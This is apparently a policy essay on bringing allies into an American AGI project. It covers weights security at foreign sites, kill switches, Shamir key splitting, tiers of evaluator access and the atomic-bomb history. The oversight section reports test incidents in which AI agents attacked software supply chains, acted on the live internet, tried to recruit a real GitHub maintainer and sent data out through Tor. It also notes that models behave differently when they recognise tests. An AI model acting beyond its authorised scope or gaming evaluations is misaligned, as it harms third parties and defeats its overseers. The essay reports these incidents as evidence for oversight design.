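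A seizure might come without warning. During the Iranian revolution of 1979, the United States lost two listening posts near the Soviet border, though Iran had been a close partner only months before. The project could prepare by installing a remote shut-off. The chips would need new permission from the United States, perhaps every hour, to keep running, and would erase their keys if it didn't arrive.

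A shut-off can't recall weights the host has already copied, and a careful host would copy them before seizing the building. It can also trigger by accident. A shut-off that must be renewed every hour would need about 26,000 renewals over three years. If one in 10,000 failed because of a network fault, the project could expect two or three unwanted shutdowns. A longer interval between renewals would reduce that number but give an intruder more time before the shut-off took effect.

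### Pressure through power and permits

A host government can exert pressure by stopping work at a site, even if it takes nothing from it. In July 1975, after Congress had cut off arms sales to Turkey over its invasion of Cyprus, Turkey took control of American bases and stopped the intelligence work at them. The work didn't resume until 1978, when Congress lifted the embargo.

The host government can also shut down a data centre by cutting its power. After Iranian strikes started a fire at an Amazon data centre in the UAE in March 2026, the local fire service shut off the mains power and the generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to restore power (404 Media). That was a sensible precaution, but the same officials could have refused permission for other reasons. The UAE's head of cybersecurity said in November that data centres must be protected as "sovereign assets" (Khaleej Times,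 *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026). An on-site power plant would help, but it would still need fuel and permits from the host.

The project can also avoid depending on one host by splitting a training run between sites. If the ally's site supplied a third of the compute for a four-month run and closed halfway through, the other sites would need three months to finish instead of two. If it supplied half, they would need four months.

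There are two ways to split a training run across sites, and they have opposite drawbacks. In the first, every site holds a complete copy of the model, trains it on different data and exchanges updates with the others. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes these exchanges hundreds of times less frequent than in ordinary training. If one site closes, the others can continue, but every site holds weights worth stealing.

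In the second, each site holds only some of the model's layers, so no foreign site has the whole model. The two halves must then communicate constantly. Take an invented model whose layers pass on 16,000 numbers for each token, at two bytes per number, and which trains on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days. The traffic in each direction would be

30 × 10¹² tokens × 16,000 × 2 bytes ÷ 7.8 million seconds ≈ 120 gigabytes per second.

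A modern undersea cable could carry the traffic between the two sites, but the run would stop if the cable broke or either site closed, which would give the host more leverage. The project would also have to give up its strict cap on outgoing traffic. The foreign site would send out as much data about every eight seconds as its half of a 2-terabyte model contains, so guards would find a theft much harder to notice.

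### Missiles and drones

The war with Iran has shown that an adversary may attack American companies' data centres abroad. In early March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. The Bahrain region lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline.

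In September AWS said it couldn't recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved. AWS has promised its next report on Bahrain for early 2027.

Iran has threatened the Stargate site in the UAE. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the location, which the companies hadn't made public. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Officials and executives told Reuters that the UAE is now likely to spread the planned campus across several places and is considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and air defences (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). G42 said work was progressing as planned.

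Spreading the site across more buildings would limit the damage from one strike but give the guards more to protect. The site probably couldn't be hidden. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how analysts follow construction by combining satellite pictures with permits and news reports. The Gulf isn't the only exposed region, since a site in South Korea would be within range of North Korean missiles.

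A strike could also expose secrets, because firefighters would enter the computer halls as the American staff left. The surest protection is to keep the secret weights in the United States. The project would then lose machines and time, but not the model, if the ally's site were destroyed.

The site couldn't train or run the project's main model, but it could run older models, generate training data with them, and test safety methods on models that anyone can download. Small experiments would also be useful, but only with methods whose disclosure would do the project little harm. This work is worth doing, but probably not for $7.6 billion unless the ally pays most of the cost.

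### American sites have some of the same risks

Local opposition can stop an American project as well. Epoch AI reports that Lordstown, Ohio, which already has a Stargate site, has banned future data centres, and that residents have opposed another site in Michigan. But a government project could build on federal land, where local planning rules generally don't apply. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centres.

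Building the data centers in the United States wouldn't eliminate foreign parts. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from Taiwan, and the power equipment may come from China. In 2019 federal officials diverted a large Chinese-made transformer bound for a Colorado substation to a national laboratory for examination, and they haven't published their findings. American insiders would also remain a risk, as they were at Los Alamos.

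An American site would remove the risks of having a foreign government as host. A foreign court couldn't order access to the site, and a foreign minister couldn't close it in a dispute over tariffs. Missiles and drones would also be much less of a threat. The project should therefore be able to name something that an ally's site offers and that it can't get at home.

### A checklist for the ally's site

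| Question | What the project should require in the example | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the site necessary? | Evidence that no American site could supply the same power by the same date | The ally's completion date keeps slipping |
| Who can touch the machines? | Americans build and run the computer halls; the ally's 50 power and cooling staff work outside them | Local repair crews need frequent access to the halls |
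| Whose law applies? | Immunity from searches and secret orders, in force before any equipment arrives | The ally asks for an exception for its intelligence service |
| Can the ally close it? | At least 18 months' notice, and the right to remove or destroy the chips | Politicians begin to call the site national property |
| Can the ally slow it down? | On-site power, and no more than a third of the project's training compute | Permits are late whenever the governments disagree about something else |
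| Could an adversary hit it? | Separate buildings, air defences, and copies of all work in the United States | An adversary publishes the location |
| What would a thief find? | No secret weights or methods until the ally has met every other requirement | Managers move a sensitive run there because American sites are full |

The last warning sign is the most likely to appear, because an engineer with a deadline will want to use any idle chips. In the example, the ally could have the site ready for less sensitive work in the first year, while its parliament considers the immunity law. The project trains its most capable model in the third year, so officials would have until late in the second to decide where to train it. If the law hadn't passed by then, or local crews were still entering the computer halls, the project should train the model in the United States, even if that meant a smaller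 run.

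## Giving allies oversight without the model weights

If the project trains its main model in the United States, the ally can't watch the machines, and its 20 oversight seats become its main way of learning what is happening. The people in them would want to know how dangerous the model is, whether the project follows its own safety rules, and whether the US government is keeping its promises. They can get fairly good answers without having the weights, but the access that gives the best answers also exposes more of the project's secrets.

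### A ladder of access

| Access | What an ally can check | What could leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports written by the project | Whether the project's claims fit together | Plans and test results |
| Testing through an interface, with safeguards on | How the finished product behaves | The model's answers, and so a partial copy |
| Testing before release, with safeguards off | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Dangerous answers, and weaknesses in the safeguards |
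| Inspecting the model's internals in a US-run secure room | Whether the model has abilities that it doesn't show in ordinary tests | Details of its design |
| Evaluators inside the project, with access to logs and staff | Whether the project follows its rules, and what its reports omit | Training methods, and anything else a person can remember |
| A vote or key over training and deployment | Nothing, but the ally can help to stop a step it opposes | Little, but the ally gains leverage |
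| A full copy of the weights | Anything the ally has the skill and chips to test | The whole model, for good |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what testers gain from deeper access. With black-box access, testers can only question the model and read its answers. They will find many dangerous abilities, but they can't ask every possible question, so the results depend on how well they choose their questions. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. Testers then need fewer trials to get a reliable result, but they can also use those probabilities to work out parts of the model's design. White-box access shows them everything that happens inside the model and lets them retrain it to bring out hidden abilities.

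Evaluators can have white-box access without a copy of the weights, either by sending requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers or by working on site. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators might use white-box access to reconstruct some of the weights. In the example project, allied inspectors could use terminals in a US-run room, where American staff would log each request and read every report before it left. An inspector could still memorize a training method, though the weights, at 2 terabytes, would be too large to memorize.

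More documentation can't make up for limited access to a model. Charnock and colleagues think testers who could only ask a model questions would struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave), even if they had all the training data.

Testers also need time. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside testers, including the British government's, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Extra time probably adds less security risk than anything else an ally might ask for, because two more weeks in the same locked room would reveal little that is new. The main drawback is that it delays the model's release.

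### What Britain has seen of American models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, already tests American models under voluntary agreements with the companies. According to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, so it could compare this model with earlier ones.

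AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level puzzles that involve breaking into a computer to find a hidden code. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. AISI also gave it a simulated company network to take over in 32 steps, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

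AISI couldn't say from this result whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. But the following month, a newer version completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An ally that had tested only the April version would have had an outdated picture of the model's capabilities by the middle of May.

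AISI's report on Mythos Preview covers only the model's behaviour, so the public can't tell whether British testers also saw the weights, the training methods or anything inside the model. AISI has looked beyond the models in other work. In July it described its attempts to defeat the monitors that AI companies use on their own systems.

British tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show why an ally might want more than the developer's own account. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorized target 48 per cent of the time, and Astra 0 per cent, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. On 28 September Britain's AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often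 than earlier OpenAI models did.

These results are compatible because the tests were different. OpenAI also described outside findings of this kind in its longer technical report, but an overseer who had read only the announcement would have been misled.

### When the test laboratory is the weak point

Testing by allies can also cause accidents. In late July 2026 AISI ran a cyber exercise with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To match a human attacker's conditions, it turned off the developers' cyber filters and connected the agents to the open internet. The agents were supposed to attack only the simulated networks. AISI's technical paper, as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, reports 19 instances across 122 attempts of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. OpenAI says two of the 19 involved its model.

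In the worst incident, Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real project to help with its attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. But AISI began investigating only on 28 July, three days after the activity began, when its monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI has since tightened internet access and added monitoring that can stop an agent in real time, according to SecurityBrief UK.

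AISI found the problem itself and published it, which is a good sign in a partner, but a classified project couldn't accept three days of unsanctioned activity by its most dangerous model. Allied testers should therefore bring their tests to an American facility with no internet connection, even though this makes the tests less realistic.

The risk of distillation is another reason to keep the testing in the American facility. A daily limit on questions would guard against it, but serious testing needs far more text than such a limit allows. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated networks. Ten attempts could use a billion, a quarter of the 4 billion that were enough for distillation in DeepSeek's case. The model reads much of the text in these tests rather than writing it, which reduces the risk, but the transcripts should still stay in the facility.

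### Evaluators inside the companies

Testers see what a model does, but not how its developer made it or what happened when something went wrong. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would give outside evaluators permanent access, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. They would have employee-level access and could check whether staff follow safety practices, report incidents and examine the model during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

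Amodei's reason was that Anthropic's safety reports already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The admission is striking because Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed in June that every frontier developer publish regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator.

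The September promises are a precedent for the method but not for allied access, because they concern independent evaluators and neither company offered places to foreign governments. They are also voluntary, so a company could withdraw them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation alongside a list of voluntary steps. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the critic thezvi writes that even Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate.

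Washington may also want to withhold some information from its allies. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want companies to publish much more about how they use AI to do AI research, but they accept that some of this information may need to go only to the US government. They describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July that would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An AGI agreement could require that the ally's overseers also receive these reports within 72 hours.

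Embedded evaluators would be valuable to an ally because they could read the training logs and question the researchers. That access would also worry a security officer, because it would teach them the project's methods, so the project should count them as insiders. If all 20 overseers had such access and each leaked at five times the working rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of a leak among them over three years would be about 3 per cent. If only two had it, the chance would be 0.3 per cent.

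Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries that would suit those two evaluators. Their accounts could expire automatically, and they could see only the records they need. The project might also bar them from evaluating other developers during the same period, since people who move between laboratories can unintentionally carry know-how with them.

Allied evaluators could also contribute national security expertise that private ones can't. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators can draw on such expertise. For example, a British specialist who has read secret reports on a weapons programme may notice that a model's harmless-looking answer solves a problem that had stalled the programme.

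### Splitting a key

The United States could break a promise to honor allies' votes. Cryptography can make this harder by dividing the key that unlocks the weights so that no country can use it alone. This technique is called secret sharing, and the cryptographers Adi Shamir and George Blakley each published a method for it in 1979. A secret is split among n holders so that any k of them can rebuild it, but fewer than k learn nothing about it.

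Shamir's method uses a curve. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The project picks a curve whose height at x = 0 is 7, such as

y = 7 + 2x + 3x².

It gives the holders the heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Only one curve of this type passes through any three points, so any three holders can find it and read off the 7. For the first three holders, the sum is

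(3 × 12) − (3 × 23) + 40 = 7.

Two holders can't do this, because many such curves pass through any two points, and each may give a different secret. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after dividing by a large prime number, which ensures that two shares reveal nothing about the secret. The project would encrypt the huge weights file with a short key and split the key instead of the file.

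Now suppose each of five holders has a 10 per cent chance of losing its share to a thief, and that the thefts are independent. The thief needs at least three shares, and the chance of getting them is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent.

If each of the five held a full copy of the weights instead, the thief would need to steal only one, and the chance of success would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent.

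Requiring more shares makes theft harder, but it also makes the owners more likely to lock themselves out. The last column assumes that each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being unable or unwilling to supply its share when the project needs it.

| Shares needed, out of five | Chance a thief gets enough | Chance the owners can't supply enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
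| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

### Why the real protection is smaller

The 0.9 per cent figure holds only if the thefts are independent, and thefts from allies may well be linked. Five governments might store their shares on the same brand of device, or one spy ring might reach several of them. Suppose that half of each holder's 10 per cent risk comes from a single flaw that would expose all five shares at once. The thief's chance of getting at least three shares then rises to about 5 per cent, six times the earlier figure. Using different equipment and suppliers in each country would reduce the linked risk.

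The more serious problem is that the data centre has to decrypt the weights before its chips can run them, and a thief already inside can copy them then. Methods exist for computing on encrypted data, but they are far too slow for a frontier model. If thieves have a 5 per cent chance of stealing the weights from the data centre, adding the 0.9 per cent risk from the shares gives a total of about 5.8 per cent, and even perfect protection of the shares would only reduce that to 5 per cent.

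Training has the same problem, because the machines must constantly read and change the weights. Secret sharing is therefore most useful for weights that nobody is running, such as backups, older versions, or a finished model that the members haven't yet agreed to deploy.

### Forethought's joint custody

Forethought would apply this idea, if technically feasible, by requiring at least six of the nine founding members in its proposal to agree before the weights could be decrypted. This requirement is meant to restrain the United States, and the proposal relies on strong information security in general to stop thieves.

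The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could always block a release of the weights under the voting rule. But if any six founders can decrypt the weights, six allies could do so without the United States. A better design would encrypt the weights so that decryption requires two keys. Washington would hold one, and any five of the eight allies could together rebuild the other. Decryption would still require six founders, always including the United States.

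The allies would also object that once they had approved running the model, American operators would have readable weights in their data centres and could copy them. Refusing to unlock the next model wouldn't let the allies take back this one. That may be why Forethought also wants kill switches.

Forethought doesn't specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, small risks of an unwanted shutdown would add up quickly. Suppose each country's switch has a 1 per cent chance per year of being triggered by mistake, under pressure or by an intruder. With nine countries, the chance of at least one shutdown over three years is 24 per cent.

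### Bostrom's investors

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests a shutdown system that requires several countries to act together. Each country would regularly send the data centres a signed message, and the machines would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six would have to withhold theirs to cause a shutdown. If each country had a 1 per cent yearly risk of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of six failing within the same three years would be less than one in ten million. But Americans would control the buildings, and with enough time they might replace the part that checks for messages.

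The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes an alternative to a classified government project, in which one or more companies build AGI and people and governments around the world buy their shares. Foreign investors would get profits and votes without needing the weights or a place on the research staff. The US government could vet technical staff and put its own officials inside the company. Bostrom thinks an international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, would have much more trouble with espionage, because its staff would come from many countries and might have diplomatic protection.

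Investment looks more secure than Forethought's plan, because an ally that owns 5 per cent of a company doesn't have to protect a data centre or a share of a key. But shareholders learn only what the company tells them, so investment gives an ally no way to check whether the model is safe.

The votes may not give foreign shareholders much power either. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If Americans held one 1,000-vote share for every 99 one-vote shares that foreigners held, foreigners would own 99 per cent of the shares but have 9 per cent of the votes. Bostrom stresses that his numbers are only examples.

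Bostrom suggests that the company could keep some of its assets abroad, including model weights, to discourage the United States from seizing it. This makes sense if the main fear is an American takeover, but not if it is theft, because a full copy of the weights would be exposed to all the dangers of a foreign site. A publicly traded company also has to make disclosures to its investors, which Bostrom acknowledges could help its competitors. His model is best understood as an argument against classifying the work.

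### Can overseers see enough without leaking?

The main objection to giving allies oversight without the weights is that overseers with enough access to avoid being misled could also leak what they see. This objection holds for written reports, because the project decides what goes into them and an ally that sees nothing else can only check them for contradictions.

Tests can also mislead when nobody is cheating. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but failing doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that AISI itself has said evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which OpenAI lists as a limit on its own results for Astra. An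 ally should therefore treat a bad result as a reason to stop, but a clean one as only weak evidence that the model is safe.

The project could cheat by giving the allies a weaker model to test than the one it planned to use. The allies can guard against this with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the weights file. Changing even one number in the file gives a different code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the weights. If the model in use has the same fingerprint as the one the allies tested, it is the same model. The allies would have to trust the machine that calculates the fingerprint, so they should inspect that machine and watch it run.

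The ally can check the project's records without reading them all. Suppose the project has 1,000 incident logs and has altered 50 of them. If embedded evaluators choose 50 logs at random and compare them with the original machine records, they have a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one that was altered. This wouldn't reveal a training run that was never logged. To look for one, the evaluators could compare the total computing time in the logs with the time the chips were in use.

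The objection is weaker on leaks, because it assumes that overseers can take away whatever they can see. That assumption mostly holds for training methods but mostly fails for weights, since an inspector can study a model's internals for a month and leave with nothing that would run on a computer. The project should therefore limit how many overseers can see the methods, rather than how thoroughly those few can look.

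In the example, I would give 14 of the 20 overseers briefings, test results and a vote. Four would test and inspect the model in the secure room, and two would work inside the project. Those six could tell the other 14 their conclusions, such as "continue", "investigate" or "stop", but not the technical reasons. If all six learned secret methods and leaked at five times the working rate, the chance that at least one of them leaked within three years would be 0.9 per cent.

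Under this arrangement, an ally's ministers would sometimes be asked to act on a warning that nobody may explain to them. They already do something similar when an intelligence chief asks them to trust a source whose name they can't know. The arrangement works only if the ministers trust the six, so the ally should choose them. The United States would want to vet them, and it could abuse that power by rejecting anyone likely to ask hard questions. The agreement could allow it only a few rejections, each on stated security grounds.

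The vote could take several forms. Scholefield and colleagues propose that a network of national AI safety institutes audit the most powerful models and have the authority to pause their development. An AGI project might find it easier to accept a short pause that ends automatically. For example, 10 of the 14 voting overseers could stop a training run for two weeks while the project answered a warning. The ally could still misuse its vote as leverage, but a two-week pause would do much less damage to the American lead than an open-ended veto.

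Both sides would need to watch for warning signs. The ally should worry that oversight has become a formality if logs arrive late or edited, if each new version of the model gets less testing time than the last, or if the six never find a problem that the project hasn't already reported. The project should worry if an inspector keeps asking how a method works rather than whether it is safe, or if one of the 14 starts using technical terms that weren't in any briefing.

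## Weighing the risk of keeping allies out

The simplest answer to the ally's offer is to refuse all of it, so that the project has no allied staff, foreign site or foreign overseers to worry about. But the ally would still have its own scientists and reasons for wanting AGI, and what it did next could create new risks.

An ally kept out of the American project might build its own system, rely on Chinese models, share less intelligence with Washington, or spy on the project. If it built its own system, thieves would have a second set of weights and methods to target, possibly behind weaker security. The total risk of theft could then rise even though the American project had become more secure.

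People who favour exclusion reply that most allies lack the chips and money to build anything close to the best American models. They add that participation would itself spread the knowledge of how to build an AGI, because the 200 staff would take it home after three years. Both sides can find support in the history of the atomic bomb.

### Britain, France and the bomb

In the summer of 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and Britain passed the finding to Washington. Once the American effort overtook the British one, its leaders saw less reason to share. In January 1943 they restricted Britain to information it could use during the war, which excluded much of the most important work. British officials looked into building a bomb alone and found it would take more labour, steel and electricity than they could spare.

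Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation in Quebec on 19 August 1943. Under the Quebec Agreement, neither country would use the bomb against the other. Each also needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to tell a third party about it. A Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members supervised the arrangement.

In September 1944 Roosevelt also promised Churchill that full collaboration would continue after the war. Congress as a whole knew nothing of either agreement when it passed the McMahon Act, which ended nearly all sharing of atomic secrets with other countries. Truman signed the act on 1 August 1946. Its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, reportedly told Churchill years later that Congress wouldn't have passed it if he had seen the Quebec Agreement. An ally joining an AGI project should therefore ask for a commitment that Congress has approved,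 even if that makes secrecy harder.

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. The effort relied heavily on veterans of the wartime project. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and John Cockcroft, who had run the Montreal laboratory, headed the research centre at Harwell. On 3 October 1952 Britain tested a plutonium bomb much like the one the Americans had used on Nagasaki.

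France's programme had similar roots. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist, spent part of 1942 with the Chicago group that was learning to isolate plutonium, then joined the Montreal laboratory. After the war he led the work that gave France its first plutonium, in 1949. Lew Kowarski, who had also worked at Montreal, directed the construction of the first French reactor. France tested a bomb in 1960, and from the late 1950s it helped Israel build the reactor at Dimona, which most experts believe supplied material for Israel's nuclear weapons.

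### What each side can claim from this history

Advocates of inclusion can argue that the McMahon Act pushed Britain into a separate programme, which then leaked. Klaus Fuchs went on passing secrets to Moscow from Harwell until 1949. France's nuclear help to Israel shows that a country outside the American arrangement may also deliberately pass on what it has learned.

Advocates of exclusion can point out that Penney, Cockcroft, Goldschmidt and Kowarski all learned from the wartime project. If the United States had kept foreigners out from the start, Britain and France would probably have taken longer to build their own bombs. Secrets also leaked from the Combined Policy Committee, whose British secretary in 1947 and 1948, the diplomat Donald Maclean, was spying for the Soviet Union.

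It is hard to say how much the McMahon Act influenced Britain's decision to build a bomb, because Britain's military chiefs had asked for one before the act passed. The best evidence that sharing could have changed Britain's plans comes from 1949, when the British and American governments discussed a combined programme with most weapon production in the United States. British ministers were willing to negotiate, but Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 helped end the talks.

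Canada is a counterexample to the claim that participation leads to a rival bomb. Canadian scientists worked in Montreal, and the Canadian government had a seat on the Combined Policy Committee, but Canada never built a nuclear weapon. It had the knowledge and the uranium, so its decision depended on what it wanted and on whether it trusted its allies to protect it.

Cooperation resumed in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress amended the law to let Washington share weapon designs, but only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" in building their own weapons. Britain qualified and signed an agreement on 3 July 1958, but France didn't get the same treatment. The progress requirement gave allies a reason to build a bomb to gain access to American secrets, and an AGI project could create the same incentive if it admitted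 only allies with advanced models of their own.

Exclusion may also have made the British programme less safe. In October 1957 a plutonium reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire while its operators were trying to release energy stored in its graphite, a process they understood poorly. American engineers had more experience with graphite reactors, but the law limited what they could share. Their data might not have prevented the fire, since their reactors ran differently. Still, an ally that built AGI alone and in a hurry might repeat safety mistakes the American project had learned to avoid.

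In the example project, timing favors excluding allies. Britain needed more than six years from the McMahon Act to its first test, despite what its scientists had already learned. Even if an excluded ally needed only half as long to build a serious rival, the American project would be over by then. But AI might spread faster than bombs did, because the ally can buy chips and download Chinese models.

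### The total risk in the example project

The leak formula puts the chance of a leak from the 2,000 American staff at 45 per cent over three years. Suppose that an excluded ally has a 30 per cent chance of starting its own project, and that such a project has a 60 per cent chance of leaking. If the two leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.55 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 55 per cent.

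With the ally inside, the risk is 48 per cent if its 200 staff leak at the American rate, which is lower than the risk of excluding it. If they leak at five times that rate, the risk rises to 59 per cent and exclusion becomes the safer policy. The two policies are equally risky when the chance of a rival project is about 10 per cent at the American leak rate, or about 43 per cent at five times that rate.

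The 60 per cent figure is probably too high for a small project. If the ally had 500 people working for three years, each would have to leak at about six times the American rate to reach 60 per cent. But the figure is too low if the ally publishes its weights, as some European developers do, because a rival then doesn't have to steal them. The table shows how much this matters.

| Chance that the ally's project leaks | Break-even chance of a rival project, ordinary leak rate | Break-even chance, fivefold leak rate |
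| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 29% | None: exclusion always does better |
| 60% | 10% | 43% |
| 100%, because the ally publishes the weights | 6% | 26% |

The calculation also favours inclusion by assuming that an ally inside the project never starts its own project. The cases of Penney and Goldschmidt give reason to doubt that. At the ordinary leak rate, inclusion beats exclusion only if it cuts the chance of a rival project from 30 per cent to below about 22 per cent. An ally might join the American project to learn how to build its own, in which case letting it in could raise that chance.

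Admitting one ally wouldn't dissuade the others from building their own systems. If Washington accepted Britain but refused South Korea, the Koreans would have as much reason as before to build one, and perhaps more.

### When one leak is worse than the other

In the calculation so far, a leak from the ally's project does as much harm as one from the American project. It would probably do less, because the ally's project is likely to be behind.

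Suppose that a leak from the American project does 1 unit of harm and a leak from the ally's project does only half a unit. If both leak, count only the American one, since the thief would already have the better model. Expected harm under exclusion is then

0.45 + 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.5 ≈ 0.50.

With the ally inside, the figure is 0.48 at the ordinary leak rate, so exclusion is only slightly worse. Exclusion becomes the better policy, even at the ordinary rate, if a leak from the ally's project does less than about a third as much harm as an American leak.

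Chinese models lag the American frontier by seven months on average, so a low figure is plausible. If the ally's model were a year behind that frontier, a Chinese company would learn little from stealing it, though it might still find a useful method. A criminal group would also gain little if it could already download an equally capable open model.

A fair comparison has to discount some leaks by allied staff too. If the project kept them away from the weights and the best training methods, most of what they could leak would also do less than 1 unit of harm. Discounting both kinds of leak by the same proportion changes the comparison little.

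Even if nothing leaked, a successful allied project would put AGI in the hands of another government. Someone who fears a race would see that as a harm, because each additional competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, while someone who mainly fears American domination might see it as a benefit. A better estimate of the leak rate can't settle that disagreement.

### How allies answered the cut-off of June 2026

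The most recent evidence of how allies react to exclusion comes from the June 2026 directive, which cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two most capable models for 18 days. G7 leaders met in Évian, France, three days after the directive.

French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier AI, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He urged Washington to share its models and said France would spend more on its own industry in case cooperation failed. Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reported that the EU said the order showed its need for "technological sovereignty", and that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued it showed the danger of relying on a few American firms. Bruno Retailleau,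 a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026).

Allies also had a practical complaint. The order took Mythos 5 away from about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries that had been able to use it to look for weaknesses in critical systems such as power and water networks, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. Several delegations talked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about a "trusted partner" status for countries and companies, but the summit ended without an agreement. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but nothing binding came of it, Constantin (2026)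 reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

No ally is publicly known to have retaliated. While the cut-off was in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The European Commission kept seeking access to Mythos after Washington lifted the order, but the Commerce Department kept the power to cut access again. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to work with American technology where possible and "build around what we can't".

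*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that such restrictions encourage allies to develop their own models and push other countries towards Chinese ones. It notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. Neither example involves a US treaty ally, so both are better evidence about partner states and developing countries than about Britain or Japan.

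There is no public evidence that the order led allies to spy more, though a new operation wouldn't be visible this soon. The episode was short and involved a commercial product. An ally might accept permanent exclusion from a secret military project more calmly, since it never had access to lose. But it might react more strongly if it believed the project was about to succeed.

### What allies are building

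Allied governments have announced many AI programmes, but few would train a frontier model. The figures for Japan, South Korea and Canada are based on announcements and press reports from 2024 and 2025, and those governments may have changed their plans since.

| Government | Programme | Money | Computing power or status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven European countries | European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | Over €1 billion, partly in computing time and engineering help | 100 million GPU-hours a year under study; starts in spring 2027 |
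| EU | Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | €50 billion target | No fixed budget; planned for 2028 |
| Britain | Sovereign AI unit | £500 million | Up to 1 million GPU-hours for each start-up |
| Japan | A company to build a large domestic model | About ¥1 trillion over five years | Planned to start in the 2026 financial year |
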